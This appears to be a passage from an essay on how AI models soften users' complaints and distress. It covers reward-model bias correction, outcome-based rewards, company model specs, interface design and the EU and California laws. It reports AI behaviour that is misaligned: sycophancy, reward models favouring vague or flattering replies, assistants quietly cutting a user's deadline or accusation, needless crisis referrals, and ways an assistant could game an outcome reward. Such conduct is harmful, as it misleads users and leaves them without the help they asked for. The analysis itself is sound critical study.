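Measuring emotion alone would miss most of this. Hasan, Soumik and Shahid (2026), in *From Notepad AI to Social Media*, had a small model rewrite about 30,000 comments from collections of toxic and hateful posts in four styles, including formal and inspirational. Software labelled the emotion in each comment before and after the rewrite, and the label changed in 57–76% of cases, depending on the style and collection. Their index measures how far apart the two emotions are in pleasantness, intensity and sense of control.

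They treat softening as the goal, which makes sense for abusive text. But the index doesn't measure whether an edit preserves meaning, so an edit that deleted the tenant's deadline could score the same as one that kept it. The index also sorts every text into one of six emotions, none of them neutral, and counts approval as happiness, so it might classify a flat, polite letter as happy.

The checklist also has weaknesses. It gives the deadline and the accusation equal weight, although the deadline may do more to get the boiler fixed. It penalises an assistant for removing a false accusation, so the checker should record whether the writer agreed to each cut. A model used as the checker may also miss things, as the disagreement between Priest's two checking models suggests.

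### Correcting the reward model

A developer that finds a bias towards soothing replies in its reward model can try to remove it. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a method for removing biases related to five other features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they made 100 pairs of replies that differed mainly in that feature and asked people which reply was better. The reward models' rankings often differed from the majority's.

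The training data seems to be part of the cause. For example, when only one of two replies was formatted as a list, raters chose the list 65.5% of the time. A reward model can learn from such patterns to score lists higher, even where they add nothing.

The correction has four steps.

1. Find pairs in the training data in which neither reply has the unwanted feature.
2. Have a language model rewrite the losing reply to add the feature.
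3. Add the new pair to the data, with the original winner still marked as the better reply.
4. Retrain the reward model on the enlarged data.

In the added pairs, the feature appears only in replies that lose, so the reward model is less likely to associate it with quality. The researchers also mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena so that the new pairs would not distort the overall data.

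| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with people, average of five features | 39.4% | 32.5% |
| Disagreement with people on sycophancy | 40.6% | 44.4% |
| Disagreement with people on list formatting | 12.6% | 17.3% |
| Average gap between reward models and people in how often they chose the reply with more of the feature | 20.5 points | 10.0 points |

The average improved because disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. Disagreement rose for sycophancy because the reward models already chose sycophantic replies less often than people did, and the correction made them choose those replies even less often. Scores on a standard test of reward models hardly changed. The results concern reward models judging replies to single English questions, so they do not show how an assistant trained on the corrected scores would behave.

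Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test the method on sentiment or soothing. Their result for vagueness is the most relevant to complaints, because a reward model that scores many general claims above a few specific ones could train an assistant to write phrases like "challenges with medication timing". But most of their vagueness test questions were about research on language processing, and none were complaints.

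A developer could adapt the method by taking two replies to the nurse that aren't soothing and adding "Take a breath, this will pass" to the losing one. But the correction could go too far. In the worked example of preference training, a reward of +1 for soothing raised the share of soothing replies from 30% to 59%. If the correction brought that reward down to 0, the share would be 34%. If it overshot to −1, the share would fall to 16%, and some people having a panic attack would no longer get a soothing reply. The added data would therefore also need pairs in which the soothing reply wins because the person asked for help calming down or was in danger of acting on an impulse.

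Even with better data, the method only brings a reward model closer to what people prefer, and premise 1 is that people prefer comfort. If raters do like the soothing reply, a developer who penalises it is overruling them, and the reward model will disagree with people more often, as happened with sycophancy. The developer would need other evidence that the penalty is good for users.

### Rewarding what happens later

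That evidence could come from later outcomes. A week after helping with a complaint to a landlord, the assistant might ask whether the person sent it, whether anyone answered and whether the problem was fixed. Training could then reward the replies that led people to report good results. This would fix the main fault of thumbs-up ratings, which people give before they know whether the complaint worked.

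The choice of which outcome to reward matters as much for complaints as it does for wellbeing. An assistant rewarded whenever someone sent a complaint would learn to turn small irritations into formal grievances. If it were rewarded only for complaints that succeeded, it could increase its reward by discouraging difficult cases, which may include the most serious ones. A fairer measure would compare people with similar grievances who had been randomly assigned to different versions of the assistant, and would count valid complaints that people never made.

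Follow-up answers are also a biased sample. If 40% of complaints succeed, but people whose complaints succeeded are twice as likely to answer the follow-up question (20% versus 10%), the developer would see a success rate of 57%. People who gave up before sending anything may be the least likely to answer, so the new measure could miss the same people that ratings miss.

Some users would not want a follow-up question at all. A widow who wrote one desperate message at night may not want her assistant to bring it up the following week. It may therefore be better to check outcomes occasionally, with volunteers who have agreed to follow-up, than to use them as a reward for every conversation. Developers could still use these checks to learn whether calmer replies lead people to drop valid complaints.

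### What the companies ask of their models

Developers also write down how they want a model to behave and train it on those principles. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The values it lists are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026)).

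*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. It reads like an essay addressed to the model, and Anthropic uses it in training.

| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Attend to the circumstances of the people affected | Care about a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests |
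| Honesty | Be truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of | Tell no white lies, and don't give vague answers to placate people |
| Paternalism | Help users make their own decisions | Avoid lecturing, needless warnings and condescension |
| Autonomy | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves | Respect users' right to decide matters within their own lives |

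The two companies have much the same aims on these subjects, and neither asks its models to keep people calm. OpenAI's emphasis on helping people act for themselves supports the nurse's complaint. But the revision also added a default of following relevant social norms. In many workplaces the norm is to be polite to one's manager, so that default could justify a model's softening the letter.

Anthropic's text deals more directly with the ways an assistant can discourage expression. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and they treat deliberately noncommittal answers as a breach of honesty, which rules out the evasive replies Li and colleagues found. They also note that a person who asks for help with an essay's flow probably does not want its content changed, and they list giving someone "a watered-down version of the task" without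 explanation as a failure. An assistant that followed these two points would not quietly delete the nurse's deadline.

The constitution also lets a user who only wants to vent turn off suggestions of professional help if there are no signs of risk. It raises the concern that a model trained always to recommend such help would learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. In its example about grief, someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude should not claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that hindsight gives a clarity the owner did not have at the time.

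Some of the guidance Askell and colleagues give Claude could weaken these safeguards. Claude should not help anyone make defamatory claims about real people, and since it cannot check what the nurse's manager did at noon, it may make the accusation vaguer than it needs to be. By default, it also doesn't share its own opinions on contested political questions. It can still write a one-sided essay on request, so this default limits its ability to endorse dissent more than its ability to help users express it. Askell and colleagues also hope people will leave a conversation "feeling better off". They warn against technology that serves people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones, but a team that measured only whether people felt better off would be measuring comfort rather than long-term benefit.

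Written norms can lead an assistant to suppress distress and dissent, though they can also help prevent this. An earlier version of OpenAI's Spec asked for empathy and "rational optimism", according to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents. A model trained on that instruction might add a hopeful line to its reply to a widow even if raters had never preferred such lines. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the October revision drops most style rules. This removes some detailed instructions about tone but leaves more to the model's judgement.

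The bigger weakness is that models don't always follow the documents. OpenAI's Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect the new version of the Spec either, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

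Examples could narrow the gap by showing a model how to handle hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers. A harder example would be a furious and possibly mistaken user who wants to send an accusation tonight. Written norms are still useful to outsiders, because a researcher can hold a company to a published rule against watered-down help but not to an unpublished reward.

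### Letting users see and choose

Changes to the interface need no new training and leave more decisions with the user. The simplest is to make only the smallest edit needed, since grammar corrections alone changed meaning much less than revisions did in the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues. An assistant could correct the nurse's spelling first and offer a rewrite separately. This would not help someone who needs a rewrite because she finds formal English difficult, so the checklist of claims and demands matters more for her.

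An assistant can also show what it changed. A short note about changes in meaning would be better than marking every altered word, which is useless after a full rewrite because nearly everything is marked. For example, the assistant could write, "I took out the noon phone call and your deadline for tonight. Shall I put them back?" The original should stay on the screen with a button to use it, as in Twitter's prompts to reconsider a post.

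Hasan and colleagues propose the reverse for toxic comments, showing readers only the softened version. This would spare the target of an insult, but anyone whose fair criticism was misclassified as abuse would find it hard to learn what had happened to it.

Notes listing the model's changes work only if the model detects what it cut and the user reads them. If every edit comes with five notes, a tired user will soon ignore them. It would help to show a note only when an edit changes a claim, a demand or the name of the person responsible.

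An assistant can also ask what kind of help a person wants: "Would you like me to listen, help you think it through, or help you do something about it?" The question takes a few seconds to answer, and the assistant doesn't have to guess that the person is fragile. Asking would suit the many people who want to vent but are given a new interpretation of their situation. ChatGPT already lets users adjust its warmth and enthusiasm, but those settings control the tone of a reply, not whether it suggests breathing exercises or helps the user write to the safety office.

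People will not always choose what helps them. A nurse who has been awake for twenty hours may choose listening and forget about the letter. The assistant could save the nurse's facts and offer to draft the letter the next day. Someone who chooses listening every night may keep going over the same hurt with an assistant that never changes the subject. After several similar nights, the assistant could ask whether listening is still helping. It should also respond to signs of danger whatever the user has chosen. Under Anthropic's constitution, for example, Claude must always refer people to emergency services when a life is at risk.

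These safeguards don't help much when the organisation someone is complaining about also runs the assistant. A hospital could build its staff chatbot on Claude and tell it not to discuss emotionally difficult topics. Under Claude's constitution, Claude should generally follow that instruction. The constitution also requires Claude to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and bars businesses from turning it against users' basic interests. A nurse who wanted to talk about a difficult night would learn that the chatbot won't discuss it, but she might not learn where else to go.

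She therefore needs a way to complain that no assistant filters. The chatbot could show a permanent link to a form that sends her own words to a named person outside her ward, along with a reference number. A draft from the chatbot could accompany her words but not replace them. The hospital would get some abusive messages and many repetitive ones, and its staff might use another assistant to summarise them. Reading a random sample of complaints in full and comparing them with their summaries would show whether the summaries were leaving out deadlines and accusations.

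### What the law protects and what it encourages

The European Union's AI Act restricts AI systems that infer people's emotions, and California's companion-chatbot law requires a response to some of the feelings people express. Neither law directly prohibits an assistant from softening a complaint.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A hospital, for example, may not use software to detect anger in nurses' voices or frustration in their faces. A nurse who knows that software is scoring her face has a reason to hide what she feels, so the ban protects expression even before anyone complains. Fines for breaking the Act's bans can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

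Under the European Commission's guidelines, the EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a voice, a face or typing rhythm. This leaves a large gap for text, since a hospital chatbot can label a message "angry" because of its words without falling under the ban. The ban also doesn't cover how a chatbot responds to emotions, so it would not apply to one that told every nurse to take a breath without inferring how any of them felt.

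A ban widened to cover text might stop a university's chatbot from recognising that a student was thinking of suicide, unless the safety exception applied. A more precise rule would limit what employers may do with an inferred emotion, for example by forbidding them to use an "angry" label to delay a complaint or to judge the person who made it.

California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, a boundary similar to the one in China's rules. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every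 three hours that they are not talking to a human and should take a break.

These duties encourage more intervention, but in a narrower range of cases than China's duty to calm anyone in extreme emotion. California requires a referral for suicidal thoughts but not for rage or grief, so an operator can obey the law and still help the tenant write a furious letter.

The law's incentives are less balanced than its text. A person harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but the law gives no one a right to sue over an unnecessary referral, such as when a chatbot answers a tired widow with a hotline number. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The state can't tell from that number alone whether the referrals reached people in danger or interrupted people who weren't, and a cautious company may prefer a high count to a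 low one.

The law also requires operators to publish their protocols, so outsiders can test them. Researchers could write messages in the voice of people who are suicidal, grieving, exhausted or angry, then measure how often a chatbot misses danger and how often it makes an unnecessary referral. If regulators asked for both rates, a company could no longer look safer just by sending more people to a hotline.
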